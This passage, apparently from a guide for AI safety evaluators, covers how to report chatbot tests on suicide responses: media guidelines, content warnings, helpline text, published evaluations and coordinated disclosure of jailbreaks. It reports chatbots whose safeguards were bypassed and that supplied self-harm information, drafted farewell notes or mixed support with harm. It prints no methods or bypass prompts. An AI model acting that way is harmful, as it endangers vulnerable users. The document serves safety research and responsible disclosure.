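WHO asks writers to check charts for exaggeration, and Mindframe, an Australian programme on safe communication about suicide, warns organisations against sensational language in statements about data releases. For an evaluator, this mostly means keeping test failure rates separate from figures about real people. A failure rate of 20% among simulated users doesn't mean that the chatbot endangers one real user in five, and a chart that puts failure rates next to national suicide figures makes that mistake more likely.

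### Where the rules do not fit

WHO wrote its rules for stories about people who died by suicide. Most of them apply to a technical paper with small changes, but a few would make the paper useless if an evaluator followed them exactly, and others don't cover dangers that a chatbot creates. The interpretations below are judgements, and a suicide-prevention specialist might disagree with some of them.

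**The word "suicide" in the title.** WHO wants the word kept out of headlines, with a possible exception for articles on prevention. AFSP wants it out of the opening paragraphs as well, which would stop an abstract from saying what the study tested. The evidence for this rule is weak, since the word made no visible difference in the Toronto headlines. Niederkrotenthaler, who co-led the writing of WHO's guidance, uses the word in the titles of his papers. It seems reasonable to keep it in the title and abstract of a technical paper, where it helps researchers find the work and tells other readers the subject before they open it. A blog post or news story about the paper has a wider audience and should follow WHO's guidance.

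WHO accepts that a journalist will sometimes decide to include a method, and advises mentioning it only once, in the middle of the story and in general terms. An evaluator shouldn't use this exception when a model's answer contains method information, because readers need to know only that the model gave it, how specific it was and whether the model tried to steer the user towards help.

Samaritans notes in its advice on inquests that a coroner needs explicit detail to reach a verdict, but that much of it is unsuitable for a wider audience. Developers and regulators similarly need explicit detail.

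Samaritans' *Guidance for reporting suicides involving novel methods* is stricter, telling journalists never to name an unfamiliar method, because publicity can introduce it to a population. According to Samaritans, a previously unknown method accounted for a quarter of all suicides in one city within three years of widespread reporting of one death. An evaluator may not be able to tell which methods in a chatbot's answers are unfamiliar, so it makes sense to treat them all as unfamiliar. Samaritans also recommend neutral replacement words, such as "product", that don't bring up harmful results in a search engine. Labels that replace redacted text should also be safe to search for.

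Scholarly work can't follow the rule perfectly. Even WHO's reference list includes article titles that name methods. An evaluator can cite such an article when the argument depends on it, but should prefer another source if there is one. The evaluator doesn't need to repeat the title in the text.

**Naming the chatbot.** The same Samaritans guidance tells journalists not to name the websites or forums where someone obtained a method, since that could send other people there. Taken literally, this would also forbid naming a chatbot that supplies one, but readers can't hold the maker to account if the report hides the product's name. The case for naming a product with millions of users is strong, because most readers already know it exists and the developer can repair it. The case is weaker for an obscure companion app whose maker ignores complaints, because a vulnerable reader might first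 hear of the app from the report. An evaluator could then name the app to regulators and describe it to the public only by type, at least until someone has fixed it or taken it down.

When a model drafts a goodbye note, an evaluator can report that it did so, whether it hesitated and whether it offered help, without printing the note. WHO's rule on suicide notes is partly meant to protect bereaved families, who don't exist when the user is imaginary. WHO's other reasons still apply, because a note can romanticise suicide and encourage readers to identify with the person. There is also a greater risk than with most real notes that a reader will adapt the model's note, because it is generic. Thorn and colleagues advise young people to leave goodbye messages out of posts about their own lives, so their concern doesn't depend on anyone having died.

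**Stories and poems.** A model may refuse a direct question and still write fiction in which suicide looks beautiful. WHO has separate guidance for film and television but says the core principles apply there too, and #chatsafe explicitly includes fictional content. A short description, such as "the story presented the character's death as a happy ending", is enough to show the fault and is safer than an extract, which is more dangerous the better the model writes.

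**Deaths that people link to chatbots.** WHO holds that suicide always has several causes, so a paper that cites a lawsuit shouldn't call a product "the chatbot that killed a teenager", however harmful its replies were. But a developer can abuse this rule by answering every criticism by saying that suicide is complex, when a product can contribute to a death without being its only cause. "The family alleges that the chatbot's replies contributed to his death" is accurate, follows the rule, and leaves the court to decide how much the replies mattered. The paper should also omit the person's last messages to the chatbot, even if they are already public, because WHO would treat them like a suicide note.

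### Content warnings

Evaluators who feel uneasy about printing a transcript often put a warning above it. For research on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022) recommends leaving out harmful examples where possible. If examples are necessary to the argument, it recommends warning readers, limiting their exposure to the harmful text and separating the authors' views from what they quote. Samaritans think trigger warnings can be helpful, #chatsafe treats them as optional, and WHO's fourteen items don't include them.

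Experiments give little reason to rely on warnings. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, pooled 12 studies, most of which randomly assigned people to see a warning or not before distressing material. Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, an Australian summary of the 2022 preprint, gives the effects in standard deviations:

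| Outcome | Effect of a warning (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) |

Warnings had no measurable effect on distress and made people more anxious before they saw the material. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a warning was more anxious beforehand than about two-thirds of those who didn't. The findings on avoidance were mixed, and in some circumstances warnings made people more likely to view the material. *Caution*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that warnings don't reduce distress because they tell people that they may react badly, but not what to do about it.

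People behave much the same way outside the laboratory. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the warnings they saw and what they did next. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content, and they gave curiosity as the reason. Participants with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it than the others. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023), on an earlier study of the screens that cover sensitive posts, also reported no evidence that vulnerable users were more likely to use the screens to avoid content. These findings count against blurred figures and click-to-reveal appendices.

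These experiments mostly involved Western adults in single sessions, and the interval for avoidance does not rule out a small benefit. In National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, three researchers from the #chatsafe project report that many young people say they want warnings before content about suicide and self-harm. The researchers still conclude that how people share distressing material matters more than whether it carries a warning, and they worry that warnings will become a formality. That worry seems right for technical papers, because adding a warning takes a minute, compared with days for editing a transcript.

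Even a warning that worked well would not make method information safe to print. If 1,000 young people reached an appendix with a warning at the top and behaved like the diary participants, about 900 would read on, and the 100 who turned back would not be especially likely to be the ones at risk. The studies also measured whether people felt upset, whereas the danger of method information is that someone may use it. A reader looking for a method may even use the warning to find it. The warning is also lost when someone copies only the passage into a post. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* also suggests printing harmful examples in grey type, by analogy with blurring a picture. This could soften the effect of an insult, but readers could follow instructions in grey type just as easily.

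A warning is still a courtesy to people who have to read the paper for work or study. Vague warnings may be the worst kind, since Bridgland suspects that a bare "TW" makes people curious about what they are missing. Nobody seems to have tested whether specific warnings work better in papers like these, but they are at least more informative. An evaluator could write, "Section 4 paraphrases conversations about suicide. It contains no method information, and readers can skip it and still follow the results." If the second sentence isn't true, the paper needs more editing.

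### Help information

WHO recommends putting details of support services at the end of a story or, better, at the beginning. In a paper, the best place for them is directly below the abstract, where readers see them before they reach the results and where they are likely to stay in downloaded copies. They should also appear on the repository's front page and at the top of any appendix that describes conversations, because search engines and links can take readers straight to the appendix. If a journal wants to move them to the acknowledgements or a footnote, it is worth objecting.

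The text should be short. WHO warns that a long list can overwhelm readers and leave them unsure which service to try, and that news outlets are more likely to cut it. It also advises choosing services with a good reputation that are open day and night if possible. Two or three entries are enough for most papers: one for each country where the paper will have many readers, and an international directory for everyone else. A version for a paper with mainly American and British readers could be:

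> If you are thinking about suicide or self-harm, you can talk to someone now. In the United States, call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom, call Samaritans free on 116 123, day or night. The website Find a Helpline lists services in other countries.

Readers given a helpline's number and opening hours know what to do and when, which they wouldn't learn from "please seek professional help". Someone should call or look up each number before publication, and WHO recommends regular checks afterwards. A repository is easier to update than a PDF, so the PDF should include the date of the last check. If the test found that a chatbot gave a dead or incorrect helpline number, the paper should report the error without printing the number, in case a reader in a hurry dials it.

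### Safe answers beside failures

WHO's advice to report recovery is hard to follow in a technical paper, because there is no survivor to interview and a passage about hope would look out of place among the results. But the paper can usually quote good answers from the test instead, since most models give some. Readers need to see those anyway to understand what the raters counted as a pass.

Suppose a paper reports only that a model gave method information in 12 of 60 conversations. Readers don't learn what happened in the other 48. The paper could add: "In 31 conversations the model asked directly about suicidal thoughts, responded warmly and helped the user decide whom to call that evening. In the other 17 it gave a helpline number and ended the conversation." Developers could then compare three different outcomes and learn what to aim for. A reader in distress would also see what a decent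 response sounds like.

Researchers can briefly explain why raters preferred one answer to another. For example, they can write that raters gave credit for asking directly about suicide because asking doesn't increase distress or risk, as Thorn and colleagues explain in their list of myths. This also corrects the common belief that it does.

False claims by the model need similar treatment. If a chatbot agreed that a user would never feel better, the paper can first state that acute suicide risk is often short-term, as WHO notes, and then say that the model told the user otherwise. The order matters because, according to WHO, people tend to remember the myths from articles that set myths against facts. If a table listed a chatbot's worst statements beside corrections, readers would probably remember the statements.

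Describing failures takes less detail than many researchers assume. Samaritans' policy briefing *AI Chatbots* (2026) tells the British government, without naming any method, that chatbots have given users information on how to harm themselves and have encouraged suicide in some cases. It also cites research in which common chatbots responded better to users at low or high risk of suicide than to those in between. This finding is useful to developers and clinicians and doesn't reveal a method. A technical paper would also need to give rates, definitions and model versions, which are equally safe to publish.

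Evaluators can often print safe answers in full but have to withhold detail from unsafe ones, which could make a dangerous product look better than it is. So they should give the failure rate next to each example and pick examples by a rule, such as taking the first safe answer in a random ordering. They also shouldn't claim that the examples protect readers, because nobody has tested whether a chatbot's good reply to an imaginary user has the same effect as the stories in the recovery trials.

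Safe answers also need checking before publication. A refusal sometimes repeats the method that the user asked about. If a paper says that the model answered safely whenever the user's message had a certain feature, readers can work out what to leave out of a prompt to bypass the safeguards. Researchers should describe in the paper what was good about the answer, and report the conditions that produced it only to the developer.

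## What published evaluations printed and withheld

Between August 2025 and August 2026, four teams published widely reported tests of how chatbots answer people who mention suicide, and the teams differed widely in what they printed. Schoene and Canca (2025), two researchers at Northeastern University, tried to get detailed information about suicide and self-harm from six chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online platforms, tested ChatGPT using three invented 13-year-olds for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions for a study in the journal *Psychiatric Services*. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, ran by far the largest test.

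| Evaluation | Test | Main result | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoene and Canca | One script on suicide and one on self-harm, tried on six chatbots | Safeguards failed on four chatbots for self-harm and on two for suicide | The scripts and a description of the answers, with transcripts for approved researchers |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 60 prompts, sent repeatedly to ChatGPT | 53% of 1,200 responses rated harmful | Recordings, which Associated Press reporters reviewed |
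| McBain and colleagues | 30 questions, put 100 times to each of three chatbots | ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time | The rating method and the rates of direct answers |
| Transluce | 157 simulated users and 77 model variants | Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide | Transcripts, judgements, user profiles and rating rules |

### What counted as a failure

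The percentages in the table can't be compared with one another, because each team counted something different.

In both of Schoene and Canca's scripts, the simulated user states an intention to harm themselves at the start and never takes it back. The researchers recorded whether the safeguards held in six chatbots, counting the paid and free versions of ChatGPT separately. The paid ChatGPT and Perplexity failed both tests, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude failed only the one on self-harm, and the free ChatGPT and Pi passed both. A practising doctor reviewed the chatbots' claims and confirmed that acting on them could be lethal.

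The researchers acknowledge that they set no threshold for failure, and Claude's result shows why one would have helped. They marked Claude as failing the self-harm test but also wrote that it named no tools or methods and gave only general information. If Claude had passed, three of the six models would have failed that test instead of four. The paper also states that five of the six models gave enough information to answer the user's original question in at least one test, but its results table shows four, and nobody can settle either point without the transcripts.

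The printed scripts don't help much with checking the result. Schoene and Canca changed the wording slightly for some models and stopped early when a model kept refusing, so someone who reused the scripts wouldn't be repeating the test exactly. A one-paragraph definition of failure would have made the result easier to check and been safe to print.

McBain and colleagues defined risk more neatly. They had 13 clinicians rate each question on a five-point scale for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The team used the average ratings to sort the questions into five levels, from very low to very high risk, then counted how often each chatbot answered directly. Because the clinicians judged the questions and not the answers, readers can understand the result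 without seeing anything a chatbot wrote.

"Direct" is a crude measure because a careful factual answer and a reckless one count the same. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that the chatbots also hesitated over questions from people looking for therapeutic help, so indirect answers aren't always safe. The study collected 9,000 responses, but to only 30 questions. Asking each one 100 times shows how consistent a chatbot is, but not how it would answer questions the team didn't think of.

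The 53% in *Fake Friend* covers three invented teenagers with different problems, including self-harm, an eating disorder and substance use, so it would be wrong to quote it as a failure rate for conversations about suicide.

Transluce scored 14 behaviours separately instead of combining them into a single failure rate. It defined the behaviours with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest, such as helping with creative writing about suicide, are more exploratory. Transluce used language models to score the conversations and checked them against human ratings. The more than 50,000 conversations averaged about 650 for each model variant, or roughly four with each simulated user if Transluce spread them evenly. Separate scores are harder to turn into a headline, but they let a reader see whether a model gave practical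 help with a suicide or wrote a sad story.

### Where models stood in late 2026

The results from 2025 are now mostly out of date. GPT-4o, which failed both of Schoene and Canca's tests in the paid version of ChatGPT, is no longer available in the consumer app. In Transluce's tests, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and were much more likely than earlier models to help users reach human support.

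Schoene and Canca saw a similar change when they returned to the subject with two colleagues in *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* (2026), which tested models on 16 conditions from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, using four types of adversarial attack. Safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. Failure rates reached 100% for some other conditions, including eating disorders and major depression. Common Sense Media (2025), an American charity that reviews technology for families, had already found that answers about explicit suicide and self-harm had improved significantly, but it considered the chatbots unsafe for teenagers' mental health in general.

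The follow-up's abstract refers to six models, but Northeastern University's article about it, *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, refers to eight chatbots. The article reports failure rates of 81% on sensitive mental health questions for the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but doesn't specify the versions. A journalist could easily misreport the 81% as a failure rate for suicide, where the safeguards mostly held.

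The remaining problems in how models respond to suicide are less obvious than giving a list of methods. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested the user was writing about their own suicide, and sometimes helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply, for example by recommending support and also supplying what the user asked for. An evaluator who gives credit for any mention of a helpline would pass such a reply.

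Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six major models, with compatible results. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. The research that Nix covered in October 2026 found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. This can be consistent with Transluce's finding about human support, since the referral rate could have risen a lot and still be too low.

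*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an October study, reported high-intensity harm rates of 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. Both models asked a simulated teenage girl directly about suicidal intent in their first reply, which is what most clinicians would want. A model can therefore start well and still do badly in a fair number of conversations.

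The improvement since 2025 is uncertain because Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not through the consumer apps most people had used. For current models, it found that the apps weren't generally safer than the developer interface, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. If that was also true of the older apps, the improvement is real, but nobody can check that now.

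### What the reports printed

In a disclosure note on their first page, Schoene and Canca cite AFSP's reporting guidelines and explain that they left out the prompts for their strongest attacks. They hoped to release the full version once the developers had fixed the faults. But they printed a script for each of the two tests, and their account of the results repeats some of the information about methods that the chatbots gave. The paper's title is also worded like a user's request to a chatbot.

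The researchers printed the scripts to show that ordinary conversation was enough to defeat the safeguards, and that large automated tests might miss this. Printing them also let readers judge whether a real user would write that way. But the researchers could have asked clinicians to rate how realistic the messages were and published the ratings, as Bentley and colleagues did for VERA-MH.

Their defence of the research is also hard to reconcile with what they printed. They accept that people can find the same information in research databases, but argue that chatbots make it much easier to understand and use. That is a good reason to worry about chatbots, but it is also a reason not to summarise their answers in a paper that anyone can download, because the summary keeps some of that convenience.

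A year later, the printed prompts are probably less dangerous, at least on the products the follow-up tested, but the method information is still just as usable. So the plan to release everything once the developers had fixed the faults makes sense only for the prompts.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* prints chatbots' replies word for word in an appendix. The case for quotation is stronger here because many of the harms the paper describes depend on tone. Some harmful replies were warm. In one case the chatbot was hostile and shaming, and in another its emotional closeness deepened the user's dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. A label such as "harmful" doesn't convey how a kind reply can do damage, and an automated test that looks for warmth would miss that damage.

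The same appendix shows four chatbots' replies to the same opening message, including one from Claude that raised no concerns. Printing that reply roughly follows the previous section's advice about safe answers, and the comparison is probably the most useful part for developers. Printing the harmful replies is harder to justify, because a short description of each would have made the point about tone reasonably well.

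Transluce published far more than anyone else. Its dataset contains more than 50,000 transcripts, more than a million judgements, the profiles of the simulated users and the rating rules. Transluce says it released the data so that others could scrutinise and extend the work. Readers can check its rates by reading the conversations and counting again, which readers of Schoene and Canca's paper and *Fake Friend* could not do.

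The drawback is that the transcripts cover models going back to May 2024, some of which gave much worse answers than today's models. The announcement's description of the dataset doesn't mention redaction or an application process. The judgements would make the worst answers easier to find, as in any collection sorted by severity.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine*, describes its test in detail without publishing the conversations. Its supplement includes the instructions for the simulated users, the dimensions on which the judge rated replies, the full instruction sheet for the clinicians who checked the ratings, and the clinicians' professional backgrounds. Another team could use these to build a similar test and run it on newer models, but would have to trust the original team about what the chatbots said.

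### What reached the news

Details that a team withholds from its paper can still get out in an interview. *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions*, an article from Northeastern University's own news service, quotes the researchers describing methods that the chatbots suggested. It also explains in plain language how the researchers got past the safeguards. The article probably did more to undermine the disclosure note than anything in the paper, because many more people read news articles than technical papers.

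The researchers were shocked by what they had read, and giving the details was the quickest way to explain why. They could instead have said that a chatbot gave a long, well-organised answer it should have refused to give, and that a doctor had confirmed the danger. The university's article about the follow-up opens with a content warning, but then quotes or paraphrases advice about other mental health conditions that a reader could follow.

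The Associated Press handled *Fake Friend* more carefully. Its reporters reviewed the recordings of ChatGPT's conversations with the invented teenagers and told readers they wouldn't repeat the wording of the chatbot's self-harm poems and suicide notes or the details of the harmful information. The story was still alarming and reached a large audience, which is good evidence that journalists don't need method information to draw attention to a chatbot's failures.

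In its coverage of McBain and colleagues' study, 404 Media repeated one of the riskier questions word for word and named two chatbots that had answered questions like it directly. The question contains no instructions, but it mentions a category of method, and readers could try the exact wording on the named chatbots. PsyPost's account of the study's design instead describes the questions by topic, which is enough detail for nearly any reader: policy and statistics, the process of suicide attempts, and requests for therapeutic guidance.

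The outlets also drew different conclusions from the same results. 404 Media emphasised ChatGPT's 78% for high-risk questions. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low- and High-Risk Suicide Questions* (2025) emphasised that the chatbots generally did well on questions at both ends of the scale. Both are correct, because "high" and "very high" were separate levels, but HealthDay's headline omits "very" and so appears to contradict 404 Media's story.

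### Who could get the rest

In their disclosure note, Schoene and Canca offer full transcripts to researchers who ask for them and have approval from an institutional review board (a US research ethics committee). Elsewhere in the paper, they offer the prompts and answers on request without mentioning ethics approval. They may have meant the same thing both times, but someone they refused for lacking approval could reasonably complain.

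Requiring ethics approval is sensible in some ways, because it ensures that somebody outside the requesting team has looked at its plans and keeps out people who are merely curious. But ethics committees exist mainly to protect human participants, and a study of transcripts with invented users has none. A committee might well say that the project doesn't need its approval, leaving an honest researcher without the required document. The requirement also excludes journalists, charities and most regulators, even though they have good reasons to check a claim about a product that teenagers use.

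The Center for Countering Digital Hate showed recordings to reporters, so the Associated Press could confirm that ChatGPT had given the answers. That matters when a campaign group accuses a company. The Associated Press couldn't confirm the 53% figure in the same way, because it depends on how the group rated 1,200 responses. Someone would have to rate at least a sample of them again, using the same definition of harm, to check it.

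Developers have also begun to publish their own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers a wide range of mental health conversations because most earlier tests focused on emergencies. Other companies and researchers can now run the same test, which is welcome. But a company's test of its own products doesn't replace outside evaluation, and OpenAI can train its models with the benchmark in mind.

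### What the developers knew

Schoene and Canca told OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity about their results before publishing. In the paper, they write that the companies acknowledged receipt. According to the university's article, the acknowledgements were automatic, and the researchers got no further reply despite several attempts. For the follow-up, the researchers again tried repeatedly to reach the companies and heard nothing.

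Keeping prompts back to give developers time makes less sense if nobody at the company seems to be reading the emails. That silence would have given the researchers some justification for publishing more to put pressure on the companies. It wouldn't have justified printing method information, which puts readers at risk without giving a developer any additional reason to act. How long an evaluator should wait in this situation is a separate, debated question.

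Companies may have acted on the paper without replying. Their safeguards for suicide and self-harm improved considerably over the following year, but they were also facing lawsuits, pressure from regulators and criticism from other researchers. Outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, the paper contributed.

OpenAI had seen *Fake Friend* by the time the Associated Press published its story, and told the AP that it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. This is closer to a request for comment than to coordinated disclosure, because a day is enough time to write a statement but not to retrain and test a model.

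Transluce went much further, working with developers while it built the test. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic analysed how people talk to their chatbots about mental health and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access so that it could compare their consumer apps with the developer interfaces that most evaluators use.

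This cooperation produced findings that an outsider couldn't have obtained, but it also meant that Transluce was grading companies whose goodwill it partly depended on. Five of the eight developers in the study, including Meta and DeepSeek, had no such arrangement, so a reader might wonder whether the other three got an advantage. Transluce responded by publishing a template of the agreements it signed and a disclosure of how its working conditions might affect its independence, which follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can look up what the companies were allowed to control, which is better than a general assurance that the evaluator was independent. More evaluators should publish such disclosures, even if their only contact with a company was an email that got no reply.

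### Where the practices conflict

All four evaluations share some practices that seem uncontroversial. The teams used invented users or hypothetical questions, so they didn't expose anyone in crisis to a chatbot that might fail. They named the products and reported how many failed or how often they failed. At least three of the teams also relied on clinicians, though a doctor who reviews the worst answers has a much smaller role than a panel that defines harm.

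Evaluators disagree most sharply about whether to release transcripts. Schoene and Canca considered theirs too dangerous to release without ethics approval, whereas Transluce released more than 50,000. The purpose of the tests explains part of the difference. Schoene and Canca were trying to extract detailed information, so their transcripts probably contain a lot of it. Transluce was testing how models treat people in crisis, and most of its transcripts probably contain no information about methods, though it seems unlikely that every one is safe to publish.

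Transluce's judges had already scored the conversations for harmful behaviour, so an evaluator could use similar scores to publish most transcripts and restrict access to the rest. Suppose that 1% of 50,000 transcripts contained method information and the judges caught 95% of those. They would find 475 and miss 25, so someone would still have to search the remaining transcripts for method information before release. That is a much smaller job than reading all of them, and outsiders could check most of the evidence without applying for access.

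## Telling developers and authorities before publication

Schoene and Canca wrote to four companies before publishing, following a custom from software security called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor acknowledges the report and has until a deadline to repair the flaw. The finder publishes the details once users have had time to install the repair, or when the deadline passes without one. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

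The best-known rules come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so a flaw fixed on day 47 is published on day 77. Otherwise, the team publishes on day 90, though a vendor that is nearly finished can ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw against users, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

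Other organisations have chosen different periods. Google (2015) listed 45 days for CERT, a centre that coordinates such reports, 90 for Yahoo and 120 for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys information about flaws. These periods are compromises between warning the public and giving vendors time, so evaluators needn't treat 90 days as fixed. They should state their deadline at the start, as Google Project Zero (2019) does in its first message to the vendor: "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline."

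### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Disclosure deadlines probably speed up repairs, although much of the evidence comes from people who set them. In eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, a manager at HP, which ran the Zero Day Initiative, said nine years of its data showed vendors responding to deadlines by patching faster. HP therefore cut its deadline from 180 days to 120. Microsoft replied that faster is not always better.

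Publishing a working attack before there is a repair doesn't seem to speed up the repair. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that organisations fixed software flaws about 10 days more slowly when the attack code came out first. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without. The most serious flaws may attract both publicity and attackers, so the code may not explain the whole difference. But the data don't support publishing a bypass prompt to hurry an AI developer along.

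If evaluators announce a publication date but never print the prompts, the developer risks only embarrassment, whereas a software vendor knows that the full details will come out. Nobody has measured whether embarrassment is enough to make developers act, but it might be, since press coverage of *Fake Friend* put pressure on OpenAI without repeating the dangerous content.

### How a harmful answer differs from a software bug

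Many companies don't treat harmful answers as flaws that outsiders should report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The policies mentioned harmful or insecure output 22 times and accepted reports about it in 10 of those cases. They mentioned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, 11 times and accepted reports about them in three.

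One of Google's reasons was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That makes sense in security, where the usual worry is an attacker who harms someone else, but not for suicide, because the user is the person at risk. Other companies objected that the problem can't be reproduced consistently or, in OpenAI's words, "cannot be fixed directly". Models do differ from software in these ways, and the differences affect both the deadline and what an evaluator should hold back afterwards.

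Retraining a model or adding a filter only lowers its failure rate, whereas a software patch usually fixes a vulnerability completely. If a repaired model passes 60 test conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 conversations without a failure. So the evaluator should set the publication date in advance instead of waiting for a complete repair, and tell the developer what test result would count as a complete repair. The retest needs new prompts, in case the developer has only blocked the old wording. If the new prompts still cause failures, the evaluator should keep the old ones private too.

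The retest should also include ordinary supportive conversations. Otherwise a developer in a hurry could lower the failure rate by making the chatbot end every conversation that mentions suicide.

Several companies' models may share the same fault, so the evaluator should first try the bypass prompts on the other major products, then notify all the affected companies on the same day with the same deadline. Releasing the prompts after only some companies have fixed the fault would endanger users of products where the prompts still work, so they may have to stay private for a long time.

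Chatbots also change without notice, so the failure may disappear, or come back, between the test and the paper. Evaluators need to save dated transcripts and version details before they contact anyone, and run the test again shortly before publication. If the failure is gone by then, the paper should report both results, and the prompts should still stay private for a while in case the next update brings the failure back. A long deadline makes the original result less useful to readers, which is a reason not to go much beyond 90 days.

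Old versions of a model can remain in use in other companies' apps after the developer has replaced them in its own. Software has the same problem. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, points out that a fix passed from one vendor to another doesn't protect anyone until it reaches the user's device. For a chatbot, the extra 30 days should therefore start when the developer withdraws the old version, not when it announces a new one. The evaluator can ask for the withdrawal date and notify the makers of any popular apps that use the old model.

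Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall copies that people already have, so a 90-day repair period does little for those copies. A few weeks' notice should be enough for the developer to post a warning and for companies that host the model to add their own safeguards. The bypass prompts should stay private indefinitely because some copies will never be repaired.

Withholding details does less harm here than in software security, where publishing them helps other vendors and administrators protect their systems. A parent or doctor can't repair a chatbot, and needs to know only which product fails, how often and in what general way. These deadlines don't apply to method information, which should stay out of public reports even after they pass.

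### Where to send a report

OpenAI has a web form for reporting individual answers and, since March 2026, a programme that pays for reports of safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). The programme generally excludes jailbreaks, but it considers flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and there is a specific way to fix them. It also excludes jailbreaks that produce only information easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI could use that exclusion to reject many reports about method information, so the evaluator should explain what the chatbot added, such as encouragement or advice tailored to the user.

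Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws does not cover harmful content, but the company asks people to report such content by email, with enough detail to reproduce it. Its *Transparency Hub* also gives an address where Claude users can report safety issues and jailbreaks.

The other large American developers offer less, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and harmful content from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons and a legal complaint form, neither of which comes with a commitment to act. SpaceXAI gives an email address, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply after using it in October 2025 to report a serious weapons-related failure.

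Some reporting programmes would stop an evaluator from publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic both run restricted programmes for reporting weapons-related failures, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic forbids participants to discuss even repaired flaws outside the programme without its consent. Anyone who plans to publish should read the terms before submitting anything, and report by ordinary email instead if the terms rule out publication.

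Public bodies have few routes designed for this kind of report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. CERT accepts reports of vulnerabilities in any company's products, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts reports of security incidents. A chatbot's answer about suicide fits neither description well, though CERT may be useful when the same fault affects several companies' products. The AI Incident Database, which is public, accepts a wider range of reports.

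In the European Union, users can complain about an online service to their national regulator under the Digital Services Act, but it isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the Act covers. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has four months to comply with duties that include reducing risks to users' well-being, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses with users. An evaluator should therefore record whether the chatbot searched the web before giving a harmful answer, because the complaint may be stronger if it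 did. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions in the following months.

### Proposals for a better system

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 try to replace this patchwork with a standard form, shared notification and legal protection for testers.

Longpre and colleagues built the most developed of these, an open-source tool also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and most had no separate fields for details that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the tester used the website or a developer interface. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The evaluator can download the report or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases,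 but the tool doesn't format reports for regulators.

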